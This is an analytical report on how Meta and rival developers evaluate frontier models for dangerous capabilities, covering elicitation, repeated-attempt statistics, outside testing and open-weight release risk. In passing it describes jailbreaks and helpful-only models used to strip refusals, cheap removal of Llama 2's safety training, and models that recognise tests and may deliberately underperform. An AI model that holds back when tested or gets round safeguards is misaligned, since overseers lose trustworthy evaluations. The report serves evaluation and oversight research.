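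Few companies met this standard in 2024. Bowen and colleagues were most positive about OpenAI's card for o1, a reasoning model, because it compared the two versions and gave figures for its weapons tests. Anthropic tested a "low-refusal" version of its Claude 3 and 3.5 models for weapons risks, but didn't say how low its refusal rate was or report results with the safeguards in place. Google tested Gemini 1.5 for dangerous capabilities only with safeguards in place. It said that this model refused more often than earlier ones, but gave no rates. Google also let customers fine-tune Gemini 1.5 on any data they chose, so they could have trained the refusals away even though the model was closed.

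Meta's 2024 documents are inconsistent and leave unclear whether the teams in its weapons study had a version of Llama 3.1 that refused dangerous requests. If they did, the null result may partly reflect those refusals.

Bowen and colleagues also object that the Llama models tested "without guardrails" in *CYBERSECEVAL 3* still refused some requests to write malicious code for an attached program to run. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* usually uses "guardrails" to mean separate filters such as Llama Guard 3, so Wan and colleagues probably switched off the filters and left the models' own refusal training in place. That is reasonable for this test, which is meant to count how often a model complies.

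But Wan and colleagues use nearly the same phrase above the results of tests that measure ability. They say elsewhere that the phishing simulation used "helpful-only" versions of Llama 3 and that the volunteers in the hacking study had an "unmoderated" one. They use neither term in their account of the autonomous attacks, so readers can't tell whether refusals contributed to Llama's failure to break in. The criticism of the wording is fair, but Meta did use a helpful-only model at least once in 2024, nearly a year before it published a card for Llama 4 that doesn't mention one.

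### Tools and expert prompting

Agent software, also called a scaffold, lets a model work through a task in steps. It runs the model's commands on a computer and returns the results, which the model uses to choose its next step. Without it, even a capable model can only describe what it would do.

In its 2024 weapons study, Meta tested Llama with search, document and code tools, while OpenAI tested GPT-4 without browsing or data-analysis tools in its comparable study. In this respect Meta tried harder than OpenAI, a closed developer usually praised for its testing.

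Its hacking study was less demanding. The volunteers used Llama through a chat window that had no connection to the machine they were attacking, so they had to copy text back and forth. Meta didn't tell them which model they had or advise them on how much to use it. This is a fair test of how an ordinary user might get on, but a skilled attacker would probably connect the model directly to the tools. (An appendix to the paper also answers one objection to the study's design. Wan and colleagues randomised which of the two targets each volunteer attacked first, so a harder second target is unlikely to have hidden a benefit.)

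When Meta tested whether Llama could exploit flaws in small programs, it gave the model each problem with no worked examples and no tools. Wan and colleagues point out that Google's Naptime project, which gave models agent software designed for security research, got results up to 20 times better on the previous version of the same benchmark. A score can rise twentyfold only if it starts at 5% or less, so this figure must come from tests that the models almost always failed without the software. It still shows that a near-zero score on Meta's benchmark could become a high one without any change to the model.

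Llama did have basic agent software for the autonomous attacks, so it could issue a command, receive the output and choose the next command. But Wan and colleagues didn't try well-known prompting methods, such as asking the model to reason step by step or to write a plan before acting. They acknowledge that attackers with more expertise, or more time to spend on prompts and software, might do better. In the Llama 4 card, Meta gives no such warning about specific tests and doesn't describe the prompts or the software.

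The Future of Life Institute's table has no separate entry for prompting, so it can't show which company did this best in 2025. OpenAI has at least published a demanding standard. Its safety framework, as quoted by Stelling and colleagues, calls for the highest available system settings, a version of the model that almost never refuses and the best agent software of the day. Even then, OpenAI treats the result of any single round of elicitation as a lower bound, because these techniques keep improving after a model's release. The framework only describes what OpenAI intends to do, so readers still need the system card to find out what it did.

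### Repeated attempts

The number of attempts can change a score dramatically. Let p be the chance that a model solves a task in one attempt. The chance that it fails k times in a row is (1 − p)^k, if the attempts are independent, so the chance that it succeeds at least once is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model solves a task in 5% of attempts, its chance of solving it at least once is 46% in 12 attempts (1 − 0.95^12) and 79% in 30 (1 − 0.95^30).

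| Success in one attempt | At least once in 12 | At least once in 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 11% | 26% |
| 5% | 46% | 79% |
| 20% | 93% | 99.9% |

OpenAI used 12 attempts for its hacking challenges in 2025 and Anthropic used 30. If both had tested the same model on a set of tasks like the one in the middle row, OpenAI would have reported about 46% and Anthropic about 79%. Comparing their published scores therefore requires adjusting them using success rates for individual tasks.

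A benchmark's average is not enough for this calculation, because more attempts raise the score only on tasks that the model can sometimes do. In Meta's 2026 results for Cybench, the set of 40 hacking challenges, Muse Spark scored 65.4% with one attempt, 79.0% with ten and 82.2% with 30. If it had a 65.4% chance on every challenge, it would have solved practically all of them within ten attempts. Instead, it solved the easy ones nearly every time and never solved seven of the 40.

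The number of attempts a test should allow depends on the danger. Someone breaking into a computer can often try again easily and will know when an attempt has worked, so pass@30 is a reasonable measure. Someone trying to make a biological weapon may be unable to tell which of 30 laboratory plans is right, and trying each could take weeks, so a single-attempt score is often closer to the real risk.

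OpenAI used another method, consensus@32, for its multiple-choice questions on biological risk. The model answers each question 32 times, and its most common answer is graded. This tends to correct occasional slips, but if the model usually chooses the same wrong answer, voting makes the final answer even more likely to be wrong. Consensus@32 suits these questions better than pass@32 would, because a user can also ask a question many times and take the most common answer without knowing which one is correct.

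### Twenty-three failed attacks

The same arithmetic helps in judging a test that a model never passed. Meta ran its simulated ransomware attack 23 times with Llama 3.1 405B, and the model didn't gain initial access to the target machine in any of them. To find the highest success rate that this result leaves reasonably open, one looks for the value of p at which 23 failures in a row would happen only 5% of the time:

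(1 − p)^23 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/23) ≈ 12%

At 95% confidence, the true success rate could be as high as about 12%. A model that breaks in on 5% of attempts would have a 31% chance of failing all 23 times, and an attacker who ran it 30 times would have a 79% chance of at least one success.

The next table shows the same calculation for other 2024 tests in which a model never succeeded. The tasks differ, so the table compares only the success rates that the number of attempts in each test can rule out.

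| Test | Attempts without success | Success rate still possible |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus, each autonomy task it failed | 10 | Up to 26% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, breaking into the machine | 20 | Up to 14% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, breaking into the machine | 23 | Up to 12% |
| GPT-4o, a complete autonomy task | 100 | Up to 3% |

By this standard, Meta's test was weaker than OpenAI's but stronger than Anthropic's. Meta's own figures leave some doubt about the number of runs. Wan and colleagues report 85 in total, but the runs Meta reports for the two Llama models add up to 43. The other 42 may have used other companies' models, since they compare several. If all 85 runs had used the 405B model, the limit would fall to about 3.5%.

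The true rate was probably well below 12%, judging by Meta's description of how Llama failed. The model was good at finding open ports and network services, but it couldn't use them to get in, and every attempt to exploit a weakness failed. Repeated failure at the same early step is stronger evidence of inability than 23 near misses would be. Wan and colleagues also scored simpler steps separately, and the 70B model completed more than half of the least sophisticated ones. Other language models judged these steps, and one sometimes credited Llama with successes that hadn't happened, so Llama may have been slightly worse at them than its scores suggest.

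The 12% limit applies only to this agent software, this style of prompting and this kind of target. If Llama failed because it never made a plan, it would probably have failed in a thousand runs too, and the calculated limit would have fallen close to zero, even though an attacker who told it to plan first might still have succeeded. More runs make the estimate for one setup more precise, but testers have to change the setup to find out what the model might do in another.

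### Training on the task

Fine-tuning the model on the kind of task in the test may be the most powerful form of elicitation. The Future of Life Institute found no mention of it in any of the four companies' 2025 cards, including those of Anthropic and OpenAI, which did best on the other methods. In 2024, Wan and colleagues had listed fine-tuning among possible additions to future assessments.

This omission is easier to defend for a closed model, if customers can't fine-tune it or the company controls how they do so. In the passage that Stelling and colleagues quote, OpenAI's framework says testers should match their methods to the access users will have, and gives fine-tuning as an example for a model whose weights will be released. Of the four companies, only Meta released the weights of its leading model in 2025, so it had the strongest reason to run a fine-tuning test and report it.

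### Elicitation for Muse Spark and its rivals

A year after Llama 4, Meta described its elicitation at length. In the main Muse Spark report, Meta says it aimed for realistic estimates of the model's abilities "under maximum elicitation" and explains which version of the model it used for which tests.

For the most sensitive weapons tests, Meta used a helpful-only model. The model still refused often enough to cause problems because Meta couldn't completely remove the effects of safety data from its training. Meta then added a jailbreak, a prompt designed to defeat refusals, and asked the model for full written procedures that matched what the graders were looking for. It left the remaining refusals out of the scores, which is better than counting them as failures but could distort a score if the model mostly refused the hardest or most dangerous requests.

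Meta ran these tests on isolated computers and gave the model no tools. It therefore calls the results a lower bound and expects the model would do much better with internet access and uploaded documents. This limitation mattered little because the scores were already high enough for Meta to rate the model "high risk" before safeguards.

The cyber rating depends more on elicitation, since Meta based its "moderate or lower" verdict on low scores. In the tests, Muse Spark could run commands and Python code on a machine with standard hacking software. It had up to 24 hours for each attempt, and when its working memory filled up, the agent software summarised the earlier work so it could continue. It could also submit up to 100 answers per challenge, as human competitors can in many contests. Meta found that allowing only one submission would have lowered the single-attempt score on Cybench by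 5.6 percentage points.

Meta also checked whether its agent software was holding the model back. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can trigger known flaws in real open-source programs, Muse Spark succeeded 43.5% of the time, compared with the 66.6% that Anthropic had reported for Claude Opus 4.6. Meta then ran Claude with Meta's software and got 72.2%. Since Claude did at least as well with Meta's software as with Anthropic's, the software probably didn't cause Muse Spark's lower score. Other developers could do the same check, which only requires access to a rival's model.

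Even so, Meta's software may not have suited Muse Spark as well as it suited Claude. Muse Spark mostly read the source code and guessed at inputs that might make the program crash. Claude compiled the program, added code to trace what went wrong and used the project's own testing tools. Muse Spark had access to similar tools but didn't use them. A determined attacker could tell it to use them, so a more thorough test would include that instruction.

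The security company Irregular provided some further reassurance by testing Muse Spark with its own agent software and prompts. The model had 20 attempts at each of ten simulated attacks that required moving between several machines, and completed none of them. Meta ran the same challenges with its simpler software and found no significant difference, which is better evidence than many more runs with only one of the setups would be.

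Meta did no malicious fine-tuning, in which testers train a model to be harmful, because it assumed that users would have no access to the weights. That was reasonable for Muse Spark in April 2026, when people could use it only through Meta's products, but the results don't show what someone with the weights could make the model do.

Scores also changed quickly with new training. In July, Meta reported that Muse Spark 1.1 solved 92.9% of the Cybench challenges on a single attempt, up from 65.4% in April, and that Meta could no longer rule out "high" cyber risk before safeguards. Meta says it reused its earlier methods and notes where they differ, so most of the improvement probably came from the model. Although the April score fairly measured the model at the time, it was a poor guide to what the same model family could do after three more months of development.

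The figures that Meta reprints give a partial picture of the closed developers' cards from early 2026. Anthropic reported both single and repeated attempts for Claude Opus 4.6 on Cybench, with a score of 100% for 30 attempts. According to Meta, however, Anthropic and other developers have not published the design of the agent software behind their CyberGym scores. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.4 solved five of 11 scenarios in an earlier version of Irregular's multi-machine test, with an average success rate of 11%, but didn't disclose how many attempts it allowed. Solving five would be much more impressive after two attempts than after 50. Meta disclosed more about the agent software and number of attempts for Muse Spark than it could find in these rivals' published results.

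### Tests that a model recognises

All of these methods assume that the model is trying, but a model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. Muse Spark often recognised Apollo Research's tests, though such recognition was rare in Meta's weapons tests. Hacking challenges are obviously exercises, and Meta's instructions even warned the model that reviewers would check its work for cheating. The important question for these challenges is whether a model would hold back when it knows it is being tested.

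Repeated attempts can't show whether a model is holding back. If it holds back for the same reason every time, its attempts are not independent, and the formulas above no longer apply. The 12% limit would then describe the model's success rate while holding back, which may be far below the rate it could achieve. Removing refusals doesn't solve this, since a model can give a poor answer without refusing. Training the model on correct answers might make holding back harder, but the Future of Life Institute found no sign that any of the four companies had done this for their 2025 cards.

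The closed developers face the same difficulty. Meta also measured how well models recognise an evaluation when prompted to consider whether they are in one. Muse Spark scored 42.9, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 43.8 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 90.4. Meta gave no score for Claude Opus 4.6 because it refused too often.

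## Checking who outside the company tested the model before release

Most of the results so far come from the developers' own tests. Each company chose what to test, interpreted the scores and decided how much to publish, and stood to lose money if it concluded that its model was too dangerous to release. Outside testers can make the results more trustworthy, but only if they are free to report bad news and get the model early enough for their findings to affect the release. The phrase "external experts" in a card may refer to a consultant who helped write the questions or a government laboratory that ran its own tests.

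### Four kinds of outside involvement

A reader can place most outside work in one of four groups:

- Experts who help a company design its test. The company runs the test and reports the results.
- Contractors who run tests or attack the safeguards on the company's behalf. The results belong to the company.
- Independent evaluators with pre-deployment access, meaning access to the model before its release. They choose their own methods and publish their own findings.
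- Government institutes that test the model under an agreement with the developer. They may share their findings only with the company.

The same organisation can appear in more than one group. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, advised Meta on its biological tests for Muse Spark and ran its own evaluations of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The groups should therefore be based on the work done, and a well-known name in a card is little evidence of independent testing unless the card describes what that organisation did.

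The terms of access matter as much as the tester's identity. A reader should check which version the testers had, how long they had it, how deeply they could examine it, and who approved what they published. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes several levels of access. With black-box access, testers can only send the model inputs and read its outputs. Grey-box access adds a partial view of its workings, such as its written reasoning. White-box access includes the weights and everything the model computes on the way to an answer. Testers may also need other materials, such as training data, internal documents and a helpful-only version of the model.

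Several of the paper's authors work for METR and Apollo Research, two of the best-known outside testers. They know these arrangements firsthand, but their employers stand to gain if companies buy more outside testing.

### Outside involvement in the Llama models

Meta reported that more than 350 people took part in red teaming for Llama 2, including its own employees, contract workers and outside vendors. The effort was large, but Meta directed it and reported the results.

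For Llama 3.1, outside specialists in chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons helped Meta design its study of chemical and biological attacks. Meta does not name them. Their help probably made the scenarios more realistic, but it did not give readers an independent account of the results. The volunteers in Meta's hacking study were all its own employees.

The Llama 4 card mentions "expert-designed" evaluations without specifying whether the experts worked for Meta.

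Meta's documents for Llama 3.1 and Llama 4 do not mention giving METR, Apollo, or the British or American government institutes access before release. Some of these organisations test models confidentially, so the correct entry is "not reported", though Meta would have had good reason to mention a favourable result.

### Early access at the closed developers

OpenAI gave outsiders access to GPT-4 before its release in March 2023. The Alignment Research Center had early versions but not the final one, and it could not fine-tune them. OpenAI described the results in its own system card. Despite these limits, the testing was independent, and Meta reported no such testing for Llama 2.

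Before Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, it gave the model to the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute), which tested it and shared the results with its American counterpart. Anthropic announced that the testing had taken place, but its announcement did not include the results.

In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. These gave it access to the companies' major new models before and after release. The agreements were voluntary, and Meta was not a party to them.

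The British and American institutes then ran two joint tests, one of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in October 2024, and one of OpenAI's o1, released that December. They tested both models for biological and cyber abilities and for skill at software and AI development. They also tested Claude's safeguards and found that publicly known jailbreaks could usually get past them.

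The institutes published their own reports four weeks after Anthropic released the upgraded Claude and about two weeks after OpenAI released o1. The companies had the findings before release, so they could use them in their decisions. The institutes warned that they had worked with limited time and resources.

Early access let Apollo advise against releasing an early version of Claude Opus 4 while Anthropic could still act on the advice. Anthropic continued training the model and released a later version.

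Google DeepMind also used outside testers but disclosed less about them. It reported that outside groups had black-box access to Gemini 1.5 for several weeks, but did not name them. As late as January 2026, Brundage and colleagues noted that the company often mentioned third-party assessments without identifying the assessors. They added that outsiders usually can't tell how rigorous such assessments were or whether the assessors may discuss them. Google DeepMind therefore ranks below OpenAI and Anthropic on disclosure, but above Meta for its Llama releases, because it at least reported that outsiders had tested the model.

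### Short access and controlled publication

According to Brundage and colleagues, outside evaluators have rarely received a model more than a few weeks before launch. METR wrote that it had evaluated o3 in a relatively short time, using only simple agent software.

Short access periods limit the kinds of test that outsiders can run. Participants in the 2025 laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues worked for eight weeks, so nobody with three weeks' access could have completed a similar trial before release. Outsiders with little time will tend to run automated tests instead.

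Outside testers can also lose much of their time to technical problems. Brundage and colleagues describe software faults that appear only after hours of testing, very low limits on requests, and model updates that invalidate earlier results. Some providers switch to a weaker version when their computers are overloaded, without telling the testers. An evaluator who doesn't notice the switch will understate the model's capabilities.

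The version tested also matters, because an early version may lack abilities that later training adds, and one with safeguards may refuse testers' requests. If a card names an outside tester but not the version tested, readers can't tell how far the findings apply to the released model.

Outsiders will find it harder to judge how much control a company has over what its evaluators publish. OpenAI described its terms in some detail in its answers to a survey for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Evaluators may publish freely about tests they run after a model's release, but a confidentiality agreement requires them to get OpenAI's approval before publishing pre-release results. OpenAI also has the final say over what its system cards include about their work.

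OpenAI quotes METR as saying it made no changes to its report's "conclusions, takeaways or tone" because of OpenAI's review. That is reassuring about this report, but readers can't know about findings that an evaluator was never allowed to publish.

Payment is another possible conflict of interest. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, though some decline, and says payment never depends on the results. It names only METR and the British and American institutes as having no financial ties to it, and does not include Apollo, SecureBio or the security company Irregular. Those three may still be honest, but an evaluator that depends on a few large customers for money and access has a reason to avoid upsetting them.

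Outside testers also seldom check the company's own tests. Doing so would mean examining the company's records, repeating some of its work and judging whether its conclusions follow. In 2026, the Future of Life Institute looked for independent reviews of this kind for nine companies' leading models and found that none of the companies mentioned one.

Such reviews have been done before. METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might sabotage the company's work. Outside experts also reviewed OpenAI's safety work on gpt-oss, an open-weight model released in August 2025, only four months after Llama 4. The OpenAI review is especially relevant to Meta because it shows that a company can invite outside scrutiny before publishing a model's weights.

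### What anyone can test after an open release

Supporters of open weights can reasonably reply that Meta gave outsiders far better access than its rivals did, though only after release. Once Meta published Llama 3.1, a researcher with enough computing power could study it without asking Meta, signing a confidentiality agreement or submitting a draft for approval. By Brundage and colleagues' definitions, this was white-box access, which closed developers have granted to hardly anyone.

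Researchers with the weights can do things that an outsider testing a hosted model usually can't:

- They can train the refusals away and measure what the model does without them.
- They can examine its internal computations for signs that it has recognised a test.
- They can repeat an experiment years later on exactly the same model.
- They can keep their test questions private, so the developer cannot use them to train its next model.

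Open weights also remove many of the technical problems. Nobody can change the weights halfway through an experiment or limit the number of requests, although running the largest Llama models takes expensive hardware. More people can also take part. A company may invite half a dozen organisations to test a model before release, while an open model is available to every university, including those the company would not have thought to invite.

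Even so, the weights don't include Meta's training data, its internal test results or the records behind its decision to release the model. Outsiders could repeat Meta's weapons study with new teams, for example, but they couldn't check whether Meta had analysed its own results correctly.

The bigger problem is that testing after release comes too late to inform the decision to publish the weights, though it can still help people understand the model they have downloaded. Apollo's study of scheming appeared more than four months after Llama 3.1. If it had revealed a serious danger, Meta could have warned people and stopped distributing the model, but it could not have recalled the copies.

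An open release also doesn't guarantee that anyone will run the necessary tests. Researchers choose projects that interest them and they can pay for. A study of biological weapons with human participants is expensive, needs specialists and may produce results that are unsafe to publish. With a pre-deployment agreement, a company can at least make sure that someone has examined a particular danger by a set date.

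Outsiders can also test closed models after release, though in less depth. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google run bug bounties, which pay outsiders to report ways to make a model misbehave. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak that defeated its biological safeguards on all five of its test questions. Anthropic has offered up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak. Participants in both programmes must agree to confidentiality, so they have much less freedom than someone studying Llama. But the companies can use what they learn to fix the hosted model for everyone.

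Research published after a model's release can still inform the developer's next release. Apollo's findings on Llama 3.1 came out four months before Llama 4, so Meta had time to run similar tests on the new model, but there is no public sign that it did.

### Muse Spark and its rivals

Meta reported much more outside involvement for Muse Spark in April 2026. The table compares Muse Spark with three leading closed models from the same period, using information that the Future of Life Institute collected from company documents and survey answers.

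| | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Muse Spark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private testers named | None | Apollo, Irregular, SecureBio, Gray Swan, FAR.AI | Apollo, Dreadnode, Vaultis | Apollo, Irregular, Scale AI, Handshake AI |
| Government testers named | UK | US and UK | None | None |
| Deepest access reported | Unreleased versions, with full reasoning | Helpful-only version; reasoning where needed | Version with filters switched off | Helpful-only version |
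| Longest access | Not specified | Two to three weeks | Two to three weeks | Not specified |
| Publication | Testers may publish after company review | Approval needed for pre-release results | Google DeepMind summarises the findings | Not specified |

Meta also named Deloitte, Faculty AI, SecureBio and Frontier Design as advisers on biosecurity. They helped to plan experiments and interpret the results, among other work, so their role mostly resembles that of the outside helpers in Meta's Llama 3 study, whom Meta did not name.

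The Future of Life Institute assigns Meta's survey answers to Muse Spark, although the survey form still lists Llama 4 Maverick as Meta's leading model. The testers in the answers also match those in Meta's Muse Spark report, so the answers are not evidence that Apollo or anyone else had early access to Llama 4.

Meta did well on depth of access, giving at least one outside tester a helpful-only version, which lacks refusal training, as OpenAI did. Google DeepMind switched off the filters around Gemini 3.1 Pro, but the model would still have had its own refusal training. The company had begun to name some of its testers by then, though.

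Meta disclosed less about the terms of the testing. It did not say how long the testers had the model, whether they had financial ties to Meta or whether they could publish independently. Readers know Apollo's findings mainly from Meta's summary, which includes unwelcome results, such as the finding that Muse Spark often recognised when it was being tested. But without Apollo's full report, readers can't see what Meta left out.

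The tests did have some effect before release. Apollo's findings led Meta to do its own analysis of test recognition. An outside red team also found a few working jailbreaks, and Meta fixed most of them in its Meta AI assistant before launch.

Scale AI is a less convincing example of an independent tester. The survey asked companies to name organisations with no financial or governance ties to them, and Meta listed Scale AI first. But Meta had bought 49% of Scale AI in June 2025 and hired its founder and chief executive, Alexandr Wang, as Chief AI Officer. That role made Wang one of the two main decision-makers on the risk ratings for Muse Spark, a model about which Scale AI was supplying evidence.

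There is no sign that Scale AI's ties to Meta influenced the results, which were not especially flattering. On FORTRESS, Scale AI's test of whether a model gives in to dangerous requests, Muse Spark did worse than GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, though better than Gemini 3.1 Pro. Scale AI's work still counts as testing by a related company.

Meta told the institute that external tests of Muse Spark were complete before the model became widely available inside the company, whereas OpenAI's external tests of GPT-5.5 finished only after wide internal use had begun. Meta's practice was better in this respect, since a model can cause harm inside a company too. However, Meta also gave early versions of Muse Spark to a small percentage of its users before the general release. By then it had switched on the chemical and biological safeguards but had done only a preliminary risk assessment.

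### Meta's place in the 2026 index

Meta rose from sixth to fourth place in the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index, behind Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but its overall grade rose only from D to D+. It gained one of the two places because xAI fell from fourth to seventh. Meta scored 1.32 out of 4.3, closer to fifth-placed Z.ai, a Chinese developer, at 0.88 than to third-placed Google DeepMind at 2.01.

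Meta received a D+ for risk assessment, which includes outside testing, while the three leaders each received a C+. The institute's guide for graders describes a D as fragmented assessment with "no external review" and a C as partial assessment with little external input. Given the number of testers Meta named, a D+ seems somewhat harsh for outside input alone, but the grade also covers factors such as whether the company ran participant studies.

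These grades are a rough guide. Seven experts judged the evidence, but not all of them graded every subject, and each decided how much weight to give each part. The institute also had to trust the companies' survey answers.

The index is also inconsistent about Meta's bug bounties. Its summary says they cover "catastrophic risk factors", but the detailed evidence describes a programme restricted to privacy and security problems, such as extracting a model's training data. The detailed entry is safer to use, and it suggests that Meta, unlike OpenAI and Anthropic, was not paying outsiders to report dangerous biological answers.

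The institute stopped collecting evidence on June 3, 2026, before Meta released Muse Glimmer or Muse Spark Open. Meta's higher rank therefore reflects how it handled a closed model. The rank is not evidence of whether outsiders had early access to the open-weight models that followed.

### Rules on outside testing and audits

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish, before or when they release a new frontier model, a summary of how much third-party evaluators were involved. New York and Illinois have passed similar requirements. These laws make it harder for a company to omit this information, as Meta did for Llama, but a company could comply by reporting that no outsiders took part.

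The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is more demanding. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, a company that signs it must have qualified independent evaluators assess its model, unless the model is already proven to be as safe as an earlier one or the company can't find evaluators after a reasonable effort. The evaluators must have enough time and suitable access, which may include a version with the fewest safeguards. Signing is voluntary, and Meta publicly refused in July 2025. The EU's AI Act still applies to Meta's models in Europe, but it is less specific about outside testing.

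From January 1, 2028, Illinois will also require each large frontier developer to hire an outside auditor every year to check whether it has followed its own safety framework. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. The developer must give the auditor unredacted versions of the documents it publishes under the law. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

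The law will very likely cover Meta, given the company's size and the models it now builds. An auditor could then check whether Meta had kept its promise to publish a preparedness report for every frontier release, including open ones. The ban on financial interests should also exclude a company like Scale AI from the audit.

Anthropic's safety framework commits the company to third-party audits. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute recommended that Meta establish a way to audit its own framework.

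Even the annual Illinois audits won't replace testing before release. They check whether the company followed its own rules, so an auditor could approve Meta's procedures without testing the model. If Meta publishes a model's weights in the month after an audit, the next auditor may not examine that decision for almost a year.

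## Deciding whether an open release needs a stricter assessment

People who have downloaded a model can keep it, whatever a later test or audit finds. Researchers and companies disagree about how this should affect testing. Some want developers to meet a stricter standard before publishing a model's weights than before offering the same model as a hosted service. Others think a lighter assessment is enough, because most open-weight models are similar to what people can already get. A third group would accept the same level of risk in both cases but test the model in the form that attackers will have.

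### Who holds each view

In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), Seger, Dreksler and colleagues accepted that openness had done more good than harm for most software, but argued that some future AI models could be too dangerous for developers to publish, at least at first. Bowen and colleagues similarly consider an open release "clearly unsafe" if the model shows dangerous capabilities when tested without safeguards.

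Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued the other side in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* (2024), his letter on the release of Llama 3.1. He wrote that an assessment should start with whether a model can do more harm than information people can quickly find with a search engine. He has also argued that a small number of companies should not control advanced AI, according to CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks*. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues developed a more careful version of the comparison with existing information. They asked researchers to measure marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what existing models and tools already make possible.

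*A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, defends a version of the third view. The developer would assess what a model can do once somebody removes its guardrails and how well prepared the rest of society is, then choose the most open form of release that the evidence supports.

Meta's 2026 framework is closest to this third view. It applies the same risk levels to open and closed models, but for open releases Meta assumes that attackers can change the model's behaviour through further training. Meta has also become more selective about what it publishes. Its Chief AI Officer, Alexandr Wang, gave security and performance as reasons for keeping the stronger Muse Wonder closed, according to Kitson (2026) in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*.

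### What changes when the weights are public

The best argument for more demanding tests is that mistakes last longer. Let p be the chance that the assessment missed a serious danger, h the harm that the danger would then cause each month, and t the number of months before it ends. The expected harm from a mistake is:

p × h × t

Suppose an assessment misses a danger that a host would notice and fix within a month, while people would keep using a downloaded model for two years. If the harm per month is the same, the expected harm from the open release is 24 times as large. To bring it down to the level of the hosted release, the developer would have to reduce the chance of missing a danger from, for example, 5% to about 0.2%. These numbers are invented, but they show how a single standard of acceptable risk can require much stronger evidence for an open release.

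The difference is smaller if the host is slow to notice misuse. As Bowen and colleagues point out, someone could also steal a closed model's weights. Its developer would then be in much the same position as one that had published them.

Safeguards are also easier to remove from a model whose weights are public. In 2023, Gade and colleagues reported in *BadLlama* that they had undone the safety training of a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model for less than $200, while keeping its general abilities. FAR.AI's *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) found that the difference in dangerous capability between Llama 3 models with and without safeguards grows with model size. People also use jailbreaks to get past the safeguards of closed models, but the company hosting the model can block a jailbreak after discovering it.

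The lack of monitoring matters most for determined attackers, who can avoid hosting companies by running a model themselves. According to Meta, two Apple desktop computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each can run all of Muse Spark Open. That hardware is expensive for a hobbyist, but a well-funded group can afford it, so the size of a leading open-weight model no longer does much to stop such a group from running it privately.

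Finally, agent software and prompting methods will keep improving after a release, and the developer of an open-weight model can't restrict it when they do. In its framework, Meta says it tries to account for tools "in the current ecosystem". That is a reasonable starting point for a hosted model, which Meta can test again next year, but an open release should have some margin below the risk threshold to allow for tools that don't exist yet. Nobody knows how large that margin should be, though a model that is only just below the threshold today is a poor candidate for open release.

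### How much a release adds

Kapoor and colleagues propose six steps for estimating marginal risk, the risk that open models add to what already exists. Researchers identify the threat, measure the risk that exists without open models, and examine the defences already in place. They then look for evidence of added risk, consider how hard it would be to defend against, and state their assumptions. When Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to existing studies of cyber attacks, biological weapons and other misuse, they found too little research to judge whether the marginal risk is large or small.

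Meta's 2026 figures allow a rough estimate for chemistry and biology. The table compares Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model that Meta rated "high risk" before safeguards, with Kimi K3, a large open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The figures for Kimi K3 and Muse Glimmer come from Meta's card for Glimmer, reproduced in Unsloth's *Muse Glimmer 30B*.

| Test | Muse Spark 1.1 (closed) | Kimi K3 (open) | Muse Glimmer (open) |
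|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology troubleshooting | 53.2% | 58.9% | 41.5% |
| Work with human pathogens | 61.9% | 59.6% | 52.3% |
| Virology troubleshooting | 52.0% | 48.0% | 37.0% |
| Hazardous biology knowledge | 89.0% | 89.1% | 86.5% |
| Hazardous chemistry knowledge | 87.0% | 84.2% | 75.2% |
| Correcting laboratory protocols | 88.0% | 81.9% | 80.2% |

Kimi K3 is close to Muse Spark 1.1 on most of these tests and ahead on molecular biology. Judging by these tests alone, publishing Muse Spark 1.1's weights would add little to what people can already download. But Meta also tests how well models use computational tools to analyse and modify biological agents, and reports scores of 55.2 for Muse Spark 1.1 and 36.0 for the older Kimi K2.5, with no figure for Kimi K3. An attacker who needs help with such tools might gain much more from Muse Spark 1.1 than the table suggests.

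The figures also imply that if Muse Spark 1.1 deserved its "high risk" rating, Kimi K3 may deserve one too, and people can already run Kimi K3 without anyone's safeguards. Even if a new release adds little risk, the total may still be unacceptable. As with Meta's 2025 baseline for uplift, small increases can add up over successive releases.

Meta's current framework doesn't fully settle which baseline to use. The baseline for deciding which outcomes to worry about excludes general-purpose AI, but the definition of an uplift study lets the comparison group use "existing AI models". Meta could therefore judge the same model dangerous under one passage and harmless under the other.

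Benchmark scores also don't measure some of the risk a release adds. Thinking Machines Lab considered whether its open-weight model Inkling would make existing harmful abilities easier to use, for instance because people could customise it. The same question applies to Muse Glimmer, which scores lower than Kimi K3 on every test in the table but runs on an ordinary computer with a good graphics card. Google's Gemma 4, another open-weight model of similar size, scored higher than Glimmer on four of the six tests, so Glimmer probably added little even for people with modest hardware. Bowen and colleagues also point out that attackers can use an open-weight model to develop jailbreaks that work on closed models. Comparing the models' abilities doesn't account for this risk.

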